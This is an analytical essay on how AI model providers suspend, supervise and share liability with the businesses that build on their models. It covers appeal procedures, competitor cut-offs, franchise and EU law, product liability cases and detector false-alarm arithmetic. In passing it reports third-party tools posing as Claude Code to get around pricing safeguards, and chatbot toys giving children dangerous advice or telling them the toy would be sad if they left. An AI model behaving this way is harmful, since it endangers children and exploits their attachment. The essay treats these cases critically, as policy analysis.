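In January 2026 Anthropic tightened its defences against outside coding tools that posed as its own tool, Claude Code, to get cheaper subscription rates. Its filters automatically banned some individual subscribers by mistake. An Anthropic employee acknowledged the error and said the company was reversing the bans, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third-party harnesses and rivals* (2026). An integrator whose traffic happens to resemble abuse could also lose access by mistake, which would disrupt service for its customers.

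Developers also complain online that providers have banned them without cause. Most such reports are unconfirmed and hard to judge, since the developer may leave out the evidence the provider acted on, and the provider seldom discusses individual accounts. Counts of suspensions, appeals and successful appeals would be more informative, though a low success rate could mean either that the bans were justified or that nobody reviewed the appeals.

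A provider can also judge a product correctly but misjudge the customer whose account it runs on. Alilo advertised its rabbit as using GPT-4o mini, yet OpenAI had seen no API activity from Alilo's domain. If the rabbit did use OpenAI's model, its requests might have come through another company that also served harmless products. Suspending that company's account would have cut off those products along with the rabbit.

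Whether to suspend first and ask questions later depends on the cost of each mistake. Let p be the chance that a complaint is right, H the expected harm for each day the product keeps running, d the number of days of notice, and C the cost of suspending a product that turns out to be safe. The provider should suspend at once if

p × H × d > (1 − p) × C

Suppose a parent sends a clear recording of a toy bear giving dangerous advice, so the probability of a real violation, p, is 0.9. If a real violation is expected to cause $5,000 of harm a day, giving ten days' notice has an expected cost of 0.9 × $5,000 × 10, or $45,000. If a wrongful suspension would cost $100,000, suspending immediately has an expected cost of 0.1 × $100,000, or $10,000. The provider should therefore suspend the bear's access immediately.

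Suppose an anonymous complaint accuses a bank's help desk of giving wrong answers about fees. If the complaint has a 30% chance of being true, the harm is $200 a day, and a wrongful suspension costs $500,000, then the expected cost is $600 for waiting ten days and $350,000 for suspending access immediately. The provider should therefore give the bank notice before suspending its access.

These numbers are invented, and a provider will rarely know the real ones. But C grows with every day that a mistaken suspension lasts. A provider that decides appeals in a day can therefore justify suspending products more readily than one that takes a month, so quick appeals help to protect children as well as integrators.

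### Cutting off rivals and sparing partners

Windsurf, a start-up with an AI coding tool, lost most of its direct access to Anthropic's Claude models in June 2025. Its chief executive said Anthropic had given it less than five days' notice. News outlets had reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, though OpenAI never completed the purchase. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan gave two reasons for the cut, neither related to safety. He said it would be odd for Anthropic to be selling Claude to OpenAI. He also said Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to save it for lasting customers, according to TechCrunch's *Anthropic co-founder on cutting access to Windsurf* (2025).

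Two months later Anthropic cut off OpenAI itself, as Wired reported in *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access to Claude* (2025). Anthropic accused OpenAI's staff of breaking its terms on competing products. OpenAI replied that testing other companies' models was standard in the industry. Anthropic said it would still allow OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluation.

There is a fair case for letting providers cut off competitors. Companies can usually choose their customers, and US antitrust law seldom forces a business to supply a competitor. Computing power is scarce, so serving one customer can mean turning another away. A rival may also use its access to learn how to copy the model. But Windsurf's users had neither competed with the provider nor copied its model, and many had arranged their work around a model that their tool could suddenly no longer supply in the same way.

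Cut-offs like this one also weaken trust in suspensions made for safety reasons. If a provider cuts off one rival for commercial reasons and another for safety reasons a month later, the second will suspect a commercial motive. The provider could reduce this suspicion by saying whether each decision was commercial or about safety.

Vanderbilt's *AI Neutrality* proposes neutrality rules as a remedy. Such rules generally require a supplier to treat similar customers alike, as railways and telephone companies have long had to do by law. Under a strict version, Anthropic could have used published criteria to ration Claude among all coding tools, but could not have singled out Windsurf because of who might acquire it.

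A neutrality rule is difficult to apply because the provider must decide which customers are alike. A toy maker that had lost its access could complain that the provider still served the maker of another toy with similar faults, and a provider worried about such complaints might hesitate to suspend either. The rule should therefore let a provider act on a specific, documented danger without first proving that it has treated every other toy maker the same way. The provider could explain any difference in treatment at the appeal.

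Providers may also be too lenient with important customers. OpenAI announced a partnership with Mattel, the maker of Barbie, five months before it suspended FoloToy, a small toy maker in Singapore. Landymore asked whether OpenAI would be willing to cut off Mattel if one of its toys broke the rules. Nobody outside the two companies can know, but FoloToy was an easier customer to lose. A public record of suspensions, with reasons, would at least let outsiders compare how a provider treats large and small companies.

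### A customer that feared the provider's influence

The Pentagon went much further in response to worries about a provider's power and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The dispute began when Anthropic sought assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions.

On September 25, 2026, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explained in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's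 speech. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

The government has reason to worry if its army depends on a model and a private company can change how that model behaves or object to a mission. A hospital could have a similar but milder worry about its medical software. Many people in a democracy would also rather have elected officials than company executives decide how the military uses its tools.

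Anthropic asked for limits on two uses, and a provider can't supervise anyone if it can't set any limits. If customers treat every safeguard that a provider controls as a threat, providers will feel pressure to give up the powers that let OpenAI act on Kumma. The government could also have bought from a supplier whose terms it liked, which would have been a much milder response than labelling Anthropic a risk.

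The ruling concerned a national security designation, so it has little bearing on whether a provider may suspend a toy maker. It matters more for how providers write their contracts. A customer has less to fear from a provider's influence if the contract lists the grounds for suspension, requires notice of model changes, and identifies who can overrule a mistaken decision. Those terms wouldn't satisfy a customer that rejects all restrictions, but most integrators only want to know what to expect from the provider.

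### People who depend on the product

Embodied, a company that made an $800 robot called Moxie, went out of business in 2024. Harding recounts that the robots stopped working and parents had to tell their children they would no longer be able to talk to Moxie. No provider had suspended Moxie, but a child whose toy stops talking because of a suspension would have much the same experience.

Some toys encourage children to become attached to them. When a researcher asked Miko 3 how it would feel if she left, it answered that it would be very sad and that she meant a lot to it. Such responses may give the provider good reason to cut off the toy's access to its model, but they may also make the child more upset when the toy stops working.

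Suspending a therapy app carries higher stakes, because a user in crisis who gets an error message may be worse off than one who gets a mediocre reply. The formula for urgent suspensions counts the harm from a suspension only when the product turns out to be safe. A provider should also subtract the harm that a justified suspension does to users, and look for a narrower step if that harm is large.

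Integrators can prepare for a suspension by building a fallback. Mattel's Hello Barbie, from 2015, answered children by choosing from thousands of prewritten lines. An AI teddy bear that lost access to its model could switch to a small stock of stories and songs, and tell the child it can't chat right now. A therapy app could show crisis numbers and let users save their records. Providers could require toys, companions and health products to have such a fallback before launch.

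Families may also want their money back. Daily Voice reported that in November 2026 more than 155 child safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling chatbot toys, warn earlier buyers and offer refunds. *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* (Belsky, 2026) reported that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's had already removed the toys that PIRG criticised. Shops, unlike model providers, have buyers' addresses and payment details, so they are the obvious ones to explain why a toy has stopped talking.

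### Laws on ending a franchise or a platform account

Other businesses can destroy a smaller company by ending a contract, and lawmakers have limited how they do it. Wisconsin's Fair Dealership Law forbids a supplier to end a dealership without good cause. The supplier must normally give 90 days' written notice stating all its reasons, and the notice is void if the dealer fixes the problems within 60 days.

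California's Franchise Relations Act also requires a franchisor to have good cause to end a franchise. Good cause usually means that the franchisee broke the contract and did not fix the problem after at least 60 days' notice. But the franchisor can end the franchise immediately if it reasonably determines that keeping the outlet open would imminently endanger public health or safety.

The European Union's 2019 regulation on platforms and their business customers requires a platform that restricts or suspends a seller to give its reasons, with reference to the specific facts, by the time the decision takes effect. If the platform closes the account entirely, it must normally give 30 days' notice. The seller can clarify the facts through a free complaints process, and if the decision was wrong, the platform must reinstate the seller without undue delay.

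| Law | Notice before ending the relationship | Chance to put things right | Immediate danger to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin dealerships | 90 days | 60 days | No exception in the notice rule |
| California franchises | 60 days | At least 60 days | Can end the franchise at once |
| EU platforms | 30 days, with exceptions | No fixed period, but a complaints process | Can suspend at once, with reasons |

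Few integrators could rely on any of these laws. A toy maker that buys text from an API usually has no right to sell under the provider's name, and an API doesn't connect sellers with shoppers as a marketplace does. An app inside ChatGPT might come closer to meeting the European definition.

The notice periods in the two state laws suit a restaurant whose owner has signed a lease and hired staff, but they are far too long for a toy bear that tells children where to find pills. California's exception for danger and the European practice of allowing quick suspension if the reasons are given at the same time are better models. Wisconsin's rule that fixing the problem cancels the notice is also worth copying, because it prevents a supplier from using a minor fault that has already been corrected as an excuse to drop a dealer it dislikes.

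### A fair procedure

When a provider decides to act against a product, it should name the rule the product broke and describe the evidence. In Kumma's case, the provider could have sent FoloToy the conversations in which GPT-4o failed, because a toy maker needs to see such failures to fix them. Providers have good reason not to explain how their classifiers work, since that could help cheats avoid detection.

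The provider should give the integrator notice before suspending access, unless the danger is urgent. Ten business days seems enough for most faults. In urgent cases, the provider should suspend access immediately, send its reasons the same day, and limit the suspension to the dangerous product or feature if possible. OpenAI suspended FoloToy quickly enough to meet this standard. Whether the suspension needed to cover the whole company depends on whether FoloToy's other toys shared Kumma's settings, which outsiders don't know.

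The provider should also say what would end the suspension. For a toy, this could be a set number of clean test conversations on every model it offers, plus a working fallback. If the toy passes, the provider should restore access automatically. A later failure of the same kind would justify a longer suspension or revocation.

An appeal should go to someone who took no part in the decision and doesn't work on sales or on a competing product. A large provider can probably use one of its own employees. When the integrator competes with the provider, an outside reviewer should decide, because no internal arrangement would convince a company like Windsurf that Anthropic had judged it fairly. For urgent suspensions, two working days would be a reasonable deadline for a first answer. If the provider misses it, the integrator should at least get back any features that nobody has complained about.

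End users need a transition when a product loses access to its model. A toy company, for example, should have to tell buyers what happened, keep the toy's fallback running and explain how to get a refund. For medical or therapy software, the provider could keep serving existing users in a restricted mode for 30 days while refusing new ones, unless the software itself is the danger. If the company behind a product is bankrupt or hiding, the provider should publish a notice itself.

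The full procedure would be too much for the many accounts that spammers open and abandon. An automatic message and a simple appeal form are enough for an account with no identified business and no known users. The full procedure is for integrators that have told the provider who they are and what they sell, which also gives honest companies a reason to provide that information.

Access can stay suspended while an appeal is pending. A toy maker's talking bear, for example, can stay silent until the reviewer decides. This addresses the objection providers will raise, that they rather than the toy maker will face the press if a child gets hurt during an appeal. If the provider was wrong to suspend access, the toy maker loses two days of service rather than its business.

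## Dividing liability between provider and integrator

Suspending a dangerous toy protects other children but does not help a child it has already hurt. Her family needs to know which company must compensate them, and the provider and the toy maker need to know how they will share the cost. Tort law, which deals with civil wrongs such as carelessness, governs the family's claim. The companies can settle much of how they share the cost by contract.

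A court might order a provider to pay $1 million to a child burned by a toy, and the provider might then recover all of it from the toy maker under their contract. The child's family gets the money no matter which company ends up bearing the cost, unless the company that owes the family can't pay.

### What providers promise their customers

Anthropic supplies its models and their outputs "as is" and disclaims implied warranties, which are promises the law would otherwise add to a sale, such as fitness for a particular purpose. Customers must judge whether an output suits their use. OpenAI's agreement of May 2025, which it has since revised, went slightly further and promised that its services would match their documentation in all material respects. That promise wouldn't help a toy maker much, because a toy could tell a child where to find knives even if the model inside it matched its documentation.

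Both companies also cap what they owe a customer. Anthropic owes at most the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and nothing for indirect losses such as lost profits. As far as the law allows, the cap applies even if Anthropic was negligent and the harm was foreseeable. OpenAI's 2025 agreement had a similar cap but lifted it for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. A toy maker that spent $3,000 on Claude in a year and then lost a $1 million lawsuit could probably recover no more than $3,000 from Anthropic.

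The contracts also contain indemnities, in which one company promises to cover the other's losses if an outsider sues. Anthropic's covers claims that a customer's authorised use of its models infringes somebody's intellectual property. OpenAI offers API customers a comparable indemnity for outputs, but it does not apply if the customer ignored OpenAI's safety features or if the infringing output was combined with another company's product. Google Cloud's additional indemnity covers a listed set of generative AI services, including Gemini. Providers will evidently accept some legal risk for customers, but Anthropic's and OpenAI's indemnities would not cover a claim over an injured child.

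Customers give indemnities too. Anthropic's customers must cover claims related to their inputs or to breaches of its usage policy. OpenAI's 2025 agreement went further, requiring customers to cover any third-party claim related to their application, even if they had broken no rule. The cap did not apply to this indemnity, so the toy maker could owe OpenAI the full $1 million plus legal costs, while OpenAI would normally owe the toy maker at most a year's fees. The toy maker might still have a defence, because many US courts won't make one company pay for another's negligence unless the contract clearly requires it.

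These terms have changed. The Future of Life Institute's *Can we rely on information sharing?* (2023) compared the terms of five developers and found that all sold their services "as is" and excluded most kinds of damages. At the time, Anthropic required business customers to cover essentially any claim related to their API access, even if they had followed its rules. The indemnity it now requires from them is narrower. The institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, argued that small companies probably couldn't negotiate better terms. A large bank might be able to, but its contract would not be public.

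### Why the contract does not bind the family

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a contract can allocate a loss between the model provider and the company deploying the model, but not to the person harmed. The child didn't sign the contract, so the provider's $3,000 cap doesn't limit what the family can claim from the provider.

Parents may have accepted the toy maker's own terms when they set up the bear. In the United States, a seller's disclaimer generally does not defeat a product liability claim for injury caused by a new product. European law also forbids companies from using a contract to limit their product liability to an injured person. The family still has to show that the provider is liable, which is harder than overcoming those terms.

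### Suppliers of components in US law

American product liability law has a rule for companies that make only part of a product, set out in section 5 of the American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability. A component supplier is liable if a defect in the component causes harm. The supplier is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

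A general-purpose model is hard to call defective merely because it can explain how to light a match, since an adult camper might reasonably ask how. The family's case against the provider is stronger if the toy maker instructed the model in its prompt never to discuss fire with children and the model did so anyway.

The other ground for liability depends on how involved the provider was. Under the Restatement's commentary, giving technical advice about a component does not by itself make the supplier liable, but helping to design a component specifically for the product can. A provider that reads the toy maker's test results seems fairly safe, but one that fine-tunes a model for the bear and writes its prompt does not. As with vicarious liability, the provider takes on more risk by helping with the design than by checking the result.

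It is also uncertain whether a model is a product. The Restatement's definition mostly covers tangible things, and courts have disagreed about software. If a court regards the model as a service, the family will probably have to prove negligence.

### When the provider's name is on the box

Under section 14 of the same Restatement, a company that sells another's product as its own, such as a shop with own-brand toasters, is as liable as the manufacturer. The rule does not normally apply to a trademark owner that only licenses its name, but the owner can be liable if it participates substantially in designing, making or distributing the product.

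In *Kosters v. Seven-Up Co.* (1979), a bottle slipped out of a cardboard carton in a grocery shop, exploded on the floor and blinded a customer in one eye. Seven-Up had the power to approve the carton's design, though it neither made the carton nor required its local bottler to use it. The Sixth Circuit held that Seven-Up could be liable because of a combination of facts: Seven-Up had approved an unsafe carton and could have prevented the danger, and the customer did not know of the danger and trusted the Seven-Up name.

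The Arizona Supreme Court reached a similar result in *Torres v. Goodyear Tire & Rubber Co.* (1990), a case about a tyre that a foreign subsidiary had made under licence. It held that a trademark owner can be strictly liable (liable without proof of carelessness) if it plays a significant part in bringing the product to consumers and has the right to control how the licensee makes or distributes it.

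A provider that approves a talking bear and lets the toy maker print the provider's logo on the box would be in much the same position as Seven-Up. If the provider approves the bear but keeps its name off the box, the family can't argue that they trusted the name. A small "powered by" line without approval is also weak evidence of liability, because the provider has neither vouched for the toy nor helped to make it.

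### Garcia v. Character Technologies

A federal court in Florida considered a model supplier's liability in May 2025. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. She sued the company, its founders and Google. The founders had worked on language models at Google before starting Character.AI, and Google had supplied the company with computing services.

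Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the case. She treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims concerned its design, but not where they concerned the ideas expressed in the conversations. She also let Garcia pursue Google as the maker of a component, because Garcia had alleged that Google substantially participated in integrating its models into the app.

The judge had to assume at that stage that Garcia's allegations were true. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families in January 2026, on undisclosed terms, so no court decided whether Google was liable. Google's alleged role also went far beyond selling API access, which makes the ruling a weak precedent against a provider that doesn't know the bear exists. The ruling still shows that a component claim can survive an early challenge, and a family whose claim survives can demand internal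 documents and has a better chance of a settlement.

### Sharing the bill, and bills in Congress

When a court finds both the provider and the integrator liable, US states differ on how much the plaintiff can collect from each. Under joint and several liability, the plaintiff can recover the whole loss from either company. In Florida, each company generally pays only for its own percentage of the fault, so the plaintiff can't recover the share of a company that has no money.

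Since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability in California by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but the provider and the toy maker can still each argue that the other was at fault.

Two Senate bills from 2025 take opposite approaches to developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue their developers in federal court. A company that deploys a system could be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. The bill would also restrict contract terms that limit developers' liability. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their systems, provided the developers publish certain documentation. This protection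 would matter for medical software but have little effect on toys. Both bills lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them.

### The EU's new product liability directive

European law is clearer about software. Under Directive 2024/2853, software is a product and a component can be intangible. A digital service is also a component if the product can't perform one of its functions without it, so the model behind a talking toy bear should normally count. The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, while a directive from 1985 still governs older ones.

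The family must show that the bear was defective, that the child suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but does not have to prove carelessness. Damage includes medically recognised harm to psychological health, so a child who develops an anxiety disorder may have a claim, but one who is upset for an evening does not. If a company refuses to obey a court order to disclose relevant evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. This should help families, since the provider and the toy maker hold nearly all the records.

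If a defective model makes a toy bear defective, the model's provider and the toy maker are jointly and severally liable. The provider has a defence if the fault lies in the bear's design or in the toy maker's instructions, for example if the toy maker told the model to answer every question a child asked. That defence would not apply if the model failed to follow a sensible instruction.

Under the directive, a manufacturer can usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market. But it loses this defence if the defect comes from software, updates or connected services that are still under its control. Suppose a family buys a safe toy bear at Christmas, and in spring the provider switches it to a new model that explains how to use matches. Neither the provider nor the toy maker could easily defend itself by showing that the bear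 was safe at Christmas.

A toy maker outside the EU may be hard to sue, so the family can also claim against the importer. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A toy maker that builds on such a model is solely liable for the model's defects.

Under the directive, national law and the companies' contract mostly determine how they divide the loss. A large provider could therefore pay the family in full and then try to recover the money from a small toy maker. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made negligence claims over AI easier to prove.

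### What the economic models predict

Liability rules also influence how much each company spends on safety before anyone is hurt. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* applies the standard idea from the economics of accident law that if several companies can each reduce a risk, any company that bears none of the loss is likely to do too little to reduce it.

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, modeled this problem with one developer and one specialist company that adapts the developer's model. The two first agree how to split the revenue. The developer then chooses a level of safety, and the specialist can raise it. Customers pay more for a safer product, but each additional unit of safety costs more than the last. A regulator can set a minimum safety level for either company or both, and the companies always comply or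 leave the market.

In the paper's simplest example, if the companies split revenue equally and there is no regulation, the developer supplies 0.25 units of safety and the specialist adds another 0.25, for a total of 0.5. If the regulator requires the specialist to reach 0.49, the developer can stop spending on safety, because the specialist must then supply all 0.49 units itself. Safety falls slightly, to 0.49. The developer's profit rises from about 0.19 to 0.25, while the specialist's falls almost to zero.

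Without the rule, this trick would lose the developer revenue, because the specialist would stop at 0.25. Laufer and colleagues prove that in this version of the model, as long as the two companies share revenue, there is always some weak minimum that backfires when placed on the specialist alone.

Stronger rules for both companies work much better. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist must reach 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises from about 0.19 to 0.25. Each gains from the other's work, but neither would do this much without a guarantee that the other would too.

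These results concern safety standards rather than lawsuits. Laufer cautions in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* that the model does not measure any existing law or show whether to use liability, audits or other tools. The model also assumes that customers can recognise safety and will pay for it, but a parent in a shop can't easily tell which toy bear will still refuse to discuss knives after an hour of conversation.

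*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyzes a theoretical market with one provider and several competing customers. The customers bear the cost of accidents, and the provider earns more from a safer model because it can charge higher fees. If the provider does more safety work, its customers do less, but total safety never falls. Minimum standards for either side raise safety or leave it unchanged, although very strict ones could drive companies out of the market.

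Tsoy attributes the difference to the simplified costs in the earlier model and to its treatment of competition and bargaining. The order of events probably matters too. In Tsoy's model, the provider negotiates its fee after investing in safety, so it gets paid for saving its customers work. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, the companies fix their shares of the revenue before the developer invests, so the developer gets no reward for making the specialist's job cheaper.

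Even in Tsoy's model, the provider may invest too little in safety, because its safety work helps all its customers but each negotiates separately and pays for only part of the benefit. Tsoy finds a similar outcome when the provider is liable for accidents, since it may pass the cost on through its fees. This suggests that it matters little which company the law makes liable, as long as fees adjust and everyone can pay. But small integrators mostly accept standard terms, and some can't pay. The paper's main measure of welfare also counts harm to consumers, such as a child's injury, only if it costs a company money.

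In *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025) model one provider and two rival companies that pay to fine-tune its model. They study how consumers gain from quality and price, but don't consider safety or liability. In their model, stronger competition on quality always benefits consumers, though it lowers the rivals' profits. Stronger price competition can leave consumers worse off when fine-tuning is cheap, because companies that must cut prices have less reason to improve their products. Subsidies for computing power are worth their cost only when fine-tuning is fairly cheap and the subsidy isn't too large.

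Those results would carry over to safety only if buyers could compare products' safety, for example from published safety tests. Otherwise toy makers may compete to sell the most entertaining bear, and their lower profits would leave them with less money to compensate an injured child.

### How much of the loss each company should bear

Suppose a toy has a 1% chance of causing a $1 million injury, an expected loss of $10,000. The toy maker can run a $1,000 test that cuts the risk by 0.5 percentage points, preventing $5,000 of expected harm. The provider can run a $1,500 check that cuts it by 0.3 points, preventing $3,000. If the two find different faults, both are worth doing, because together they cost $2,500 and prevent $8,000 of expected harm.

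Each company, however, compares the cost of its own precaution with its own share of the saving. Let s be the share of the loss that the provider bears. The provider has a financial reason to check if

s × $3,000 > $1,500

which means that s must be above 50%. The toy maker has a reason to test if

(1 − s) × $5,000 > $1,000

which means that s must be below 80%. Both have a reason to act only if the provider bears between 50% and 80% of the loss.

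| Provider's share | Who acts | Remaining risk | Expected harm plus cost of precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Toy maker | 0.5% | $6,000 |
| 65% | Both | 0.2% | $4,500 |
| 100% | Provider | 0.7% | $8,500 |

In this example, making the provider bear the whole loss is worse than making it bear none, because the toy maker's test is cheaper and prevents more harm. Different figures would change the range. If the provider's check mostly found faults the toy maker had already fixed, and cut the risk by only 0.1 points, it would prevent $1,000 of harm for $1,500 and would not be worth doing.

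Courts usually divide fault after an injury, and they don't choose the percentages to produce the best incentives. Neither company can predict the result precisely. A contract can also undo the court's division. If a jury assigns 65% of the loss to the provider, but the toy maker has agreed to cover all such claims, the provider's real share is zero. The provider then has no financial reason to run its check, unless it worries about its reputation or about whether the toy maker can pay.

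### When the integrator cannot pay

Now suppose the toy maker has only $200,000, so it can't lose more than that however large the award. Its test costs $1,000 and cuts the chance of that loss by 0.5 percentage points, which is worth at most $1,000 to the company. It therefore has no financial reason to test, whatever share of the loss the law assigns to it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) makes the more general point that companies that bear only part of the harm they cause will do too little checking.

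The choice between separate and joint liability matters here. Suppose a court holds the provider 10% responsible. Under separate liability, each company pays only its own share, so the provider pays $100,000, the toy maker pays the $200,000 it has, and the child is left $700,000 short. The provider also has little reason to prevent the injury. Its own check would save the provider $300 and the toy maker's test would save the provider $500, but each costs more than it saves.

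Under joint and several liability, the provider must pay the remaining $800,000 of the award. Its own check then saves it $2,400 and is worth running. The toy maker's test saves the provider $4,000, so the provider has reason to make the test a condition of access, or even to pay for it. An indemnity wouldn't change this, since the toy maker has no money left to pay it. Joint liability therefore gives providers a reason to supervise the integrators that aren't deterred by the threat of a lawsuit.

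An integrator can also go out of business, as the maker of the Moxie robot did in 2024. In the US, bankruptcy normally pauses lawsuits against a company. People with injury claims usually rank behind lenders that hold security over its assets, and share what is left with other creditors. A buyer can often take over the business free of old claims, so a service may continue while the people it hurt recover little. Garcia had sued both Character.AI and Google, which could afford to pay. A family with a claim only against a bankrupt start-up would be in a much weaker position.

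The main objection to joint liability is that a provider with 10% of the fault could pay 80% of the award. It might protect itself by refusing small customers. Even if both companies take their precautions, the provider in the example can expect to pay $1,600 for injuries and $1,500 for its check, a total of $3,100. If the toy maker pays $3,000 a year in fees, the provider loses money on that customer even before counting the cost of running the model. Higher fees for risky products would be reasonable, but some careful small toy makers would lose access too.

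Joint liability is therefore easiest to justify when the injury is serious and physical, and the provider ran the model and was partly at fault. The provider should then be able to recover the toy maker's share from the toy maker, but an indemnity shouldn't cover the part of the loss caused by the provider's own carelessness. If the toy maker downloaded the weights, the provider should be liable only for defects in the model it released, since it can't control or charge for what happens afterwards.

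### Insurance

An integrator with insurance can pay for an injury much larger than its bank balance. Insurance can also restore its reason to test. If the toy maker bears 90% of the loss and has full cover, its test lowers the insurer's expected payout by $4,500. If the insurer gave half of that back as a discount, the $1,000 test would be worthwhile. But if an insurer charges every toy maker the same premium, the careful ones get no reward, so insurers need to see test results or audit reports.

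Providers could require integrators to hold insurance or post a bond (money set aside to pay claims) before giving a risky product access to a model. *Delegation Rights* (2026) suggests that companies offering high-risk AI agents that act on people's online accounts might have to do the same before certification. A $1 million requirement would make sense for a small company selling talking toy bears, but it would add little for a large bank that can already pay for its help desk's mistakes.

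Suitable insurance may be hard to find. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for many US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A toy maker could hold ordinary liability insurance and discover after an injury that it doesn't cover harm caused by what a talking bear said. A provider that requires insurance should therefore read the policy's exclusions as well as ask for a certificate.

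A provider could also arrange a group policy for its small integrators and add the premium to their fees. This would probably cost them less than buying cover individually, and the insurer could compare claims across many similar products. The policy should pay injured people directly if the integrator is bankrupt. If integrators buy their own cover, the provider should ask for proof of it at every renewal, because a company in financial trouble may stop paying its premiums just when injured people are most likely to need the policy.

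## Supervision at scale and through intermediaries

A provider can test one toy bear, read its maker's complaints and check its insurance policy, but it can't do this for everyone who builds on its model. OpenAI said in October 2025 that 4 million developers had built with its tools and that its API was handling 6 billion tokens a minute. Around the same time, Google counted 13 million developers who had built with its generative models, and Anthropic reported more than 300,000 business customers. These figures are over a year old and surely higher now. They also don't count products, since many developers try a model once and give up, and one business customer may run dozens of apps.

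People could never read all this text. OpenAI's API processed six billion tokens a minute in 2025, or roughly 4.5 billion words, so keeping up would have taken about 18 million people reading without a break.

Some traffic also comes through intermediaries with millions of users of their own. OpenRouter, which offers more than 300 models through one interface, serves over 5 million developers, according to an investor's report cited in Huxiu's *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026), a Chinese commentary on OpenAI's new rules for such services. A newer service, b.ai, opened in May 2026 and passed 2 million users by early July. On its busiest day it handled 18.69 billion tokens across all its models, about as much as OpenAI's API handled every three minutes in 2025.

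### A detector and a million integrators

Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 integrators, and 0.5% of them are seriously breaking its rules. Its automated detector catches 90% of these violators and wrongly flags 2% of the other integrators.

| | Breaking the rules | Following the rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4,500 | 19,900 | 24,400 |
| Not flagged | 500 | 975,100 | 975,600 |
| Total | 5,000 | 995,000 | 1,000,000 |

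Only about 18% of the flagged integrators have done anything seriously wrong, because honest integrators outnumber dishonest ones 199 to 1. A provider that cut off every flagged integrator would shut out more than four honest businesses for each bad one.

If a person spends two hours on each flag, the reviews take 48,800 hours, or about 27 staff-years at 1,800 hours a year. A 40-hour audit of every integrator would take about 22,000 staff-years. At an assumed $150,000 per staff-year, the provider would pay about $4 million for the reviews and $3.3 billion for the audits. A large provider can easily afford the reviews, but it could not feasibly audit every integrator.

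The provider would also have to follow up on what the reviewers found. Suppose the reviewers pass on 95% of the real violations and 5% of the false alarms. That leaves 5,270 integrators, of which 81% are breaking the rules. Auditing each of them for 40 hours would take another 117 staff-years, over four times as long as the reviews. Many wouldn't need a full audit, because a few conversations would show whether they were breaking the rules.

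The workload depends heavily on how often the detector wrongly flags honest integrators. If it flagged 10% of them instead of 2%, only about 4% of the flags would be correct and the reviews would take about 116 staff-years. The 27 staff-years cover only one pass through the list. A detector that ran every month and raised new false alarms each time would need about 325 staff-years of review a year.

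A flag alone can justify a small step, such as blocking one reply, because a mistake there does little harm. But a person should look at the evidence before a provider cuts off an integrator. This needn't delay an urgent suspension, since a reviewer needs only a couple of minutes to read a conversation in which a toy bear tells a child where to find knives.

### Which integrators need closer supervision

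A provider can use its reviewers' time better by sorting integrators into risk tiers. At least five facts about an integrator should raise its tier.

| Fact | Why it matters | How the provider can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Children use the product | They can't easily recognise or report bad advice | Ask the integrator, or buy the product |
| It gives health advice | A wrong answer can injure someone | Ask the integrator, or study the topics in its traffic |
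| It acts without a person checking | Nobody may catch a mistake in time | Look at which tools the model uses |
| It reaches many people | A fault hurts more of them before anyone fixes it | Check usage records |
| It uses a very capable model | Someone who misuses it can do more damage | Check which model it requests |

The provider has good evidence on reach and capability in its own records. Unfortunately, it depends much more on the integrator for facts about children and health, which matter most for a toy or a therapy app.

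OpenAI's current usage policy already reflects several of these facts. It forbids automating high-stakes actions without human review in areas such as medicine, housing, credit, employment and migration. It also has separate rules for minors, including a ban on promoting dangerous challenges to them. The policy uses these categories to define what is forbidden, but not to set how closely OpenAI will check each integrator.

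OpenAI recently reworded one of its rules to address integrators more directly. In 2025 it banned providing tailored legal or medical advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional, according to the law firm Baker Donelson. The current version bans "building or offering AI tools" that give such advice without that involvement. A provider could enforce this at sign-up by asking the maker of a therapy app to name the professional and describe what that person does.

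A model's capability matters mainly for misuse. OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which requires stronger safeguards. An ordinary coding tool might therefore belong in a higher tier if it runs on Astra than on an older model. But a weaker model doesn't make a toy bear safer for a four-year-old, and may make the toy worse at following its instructions.

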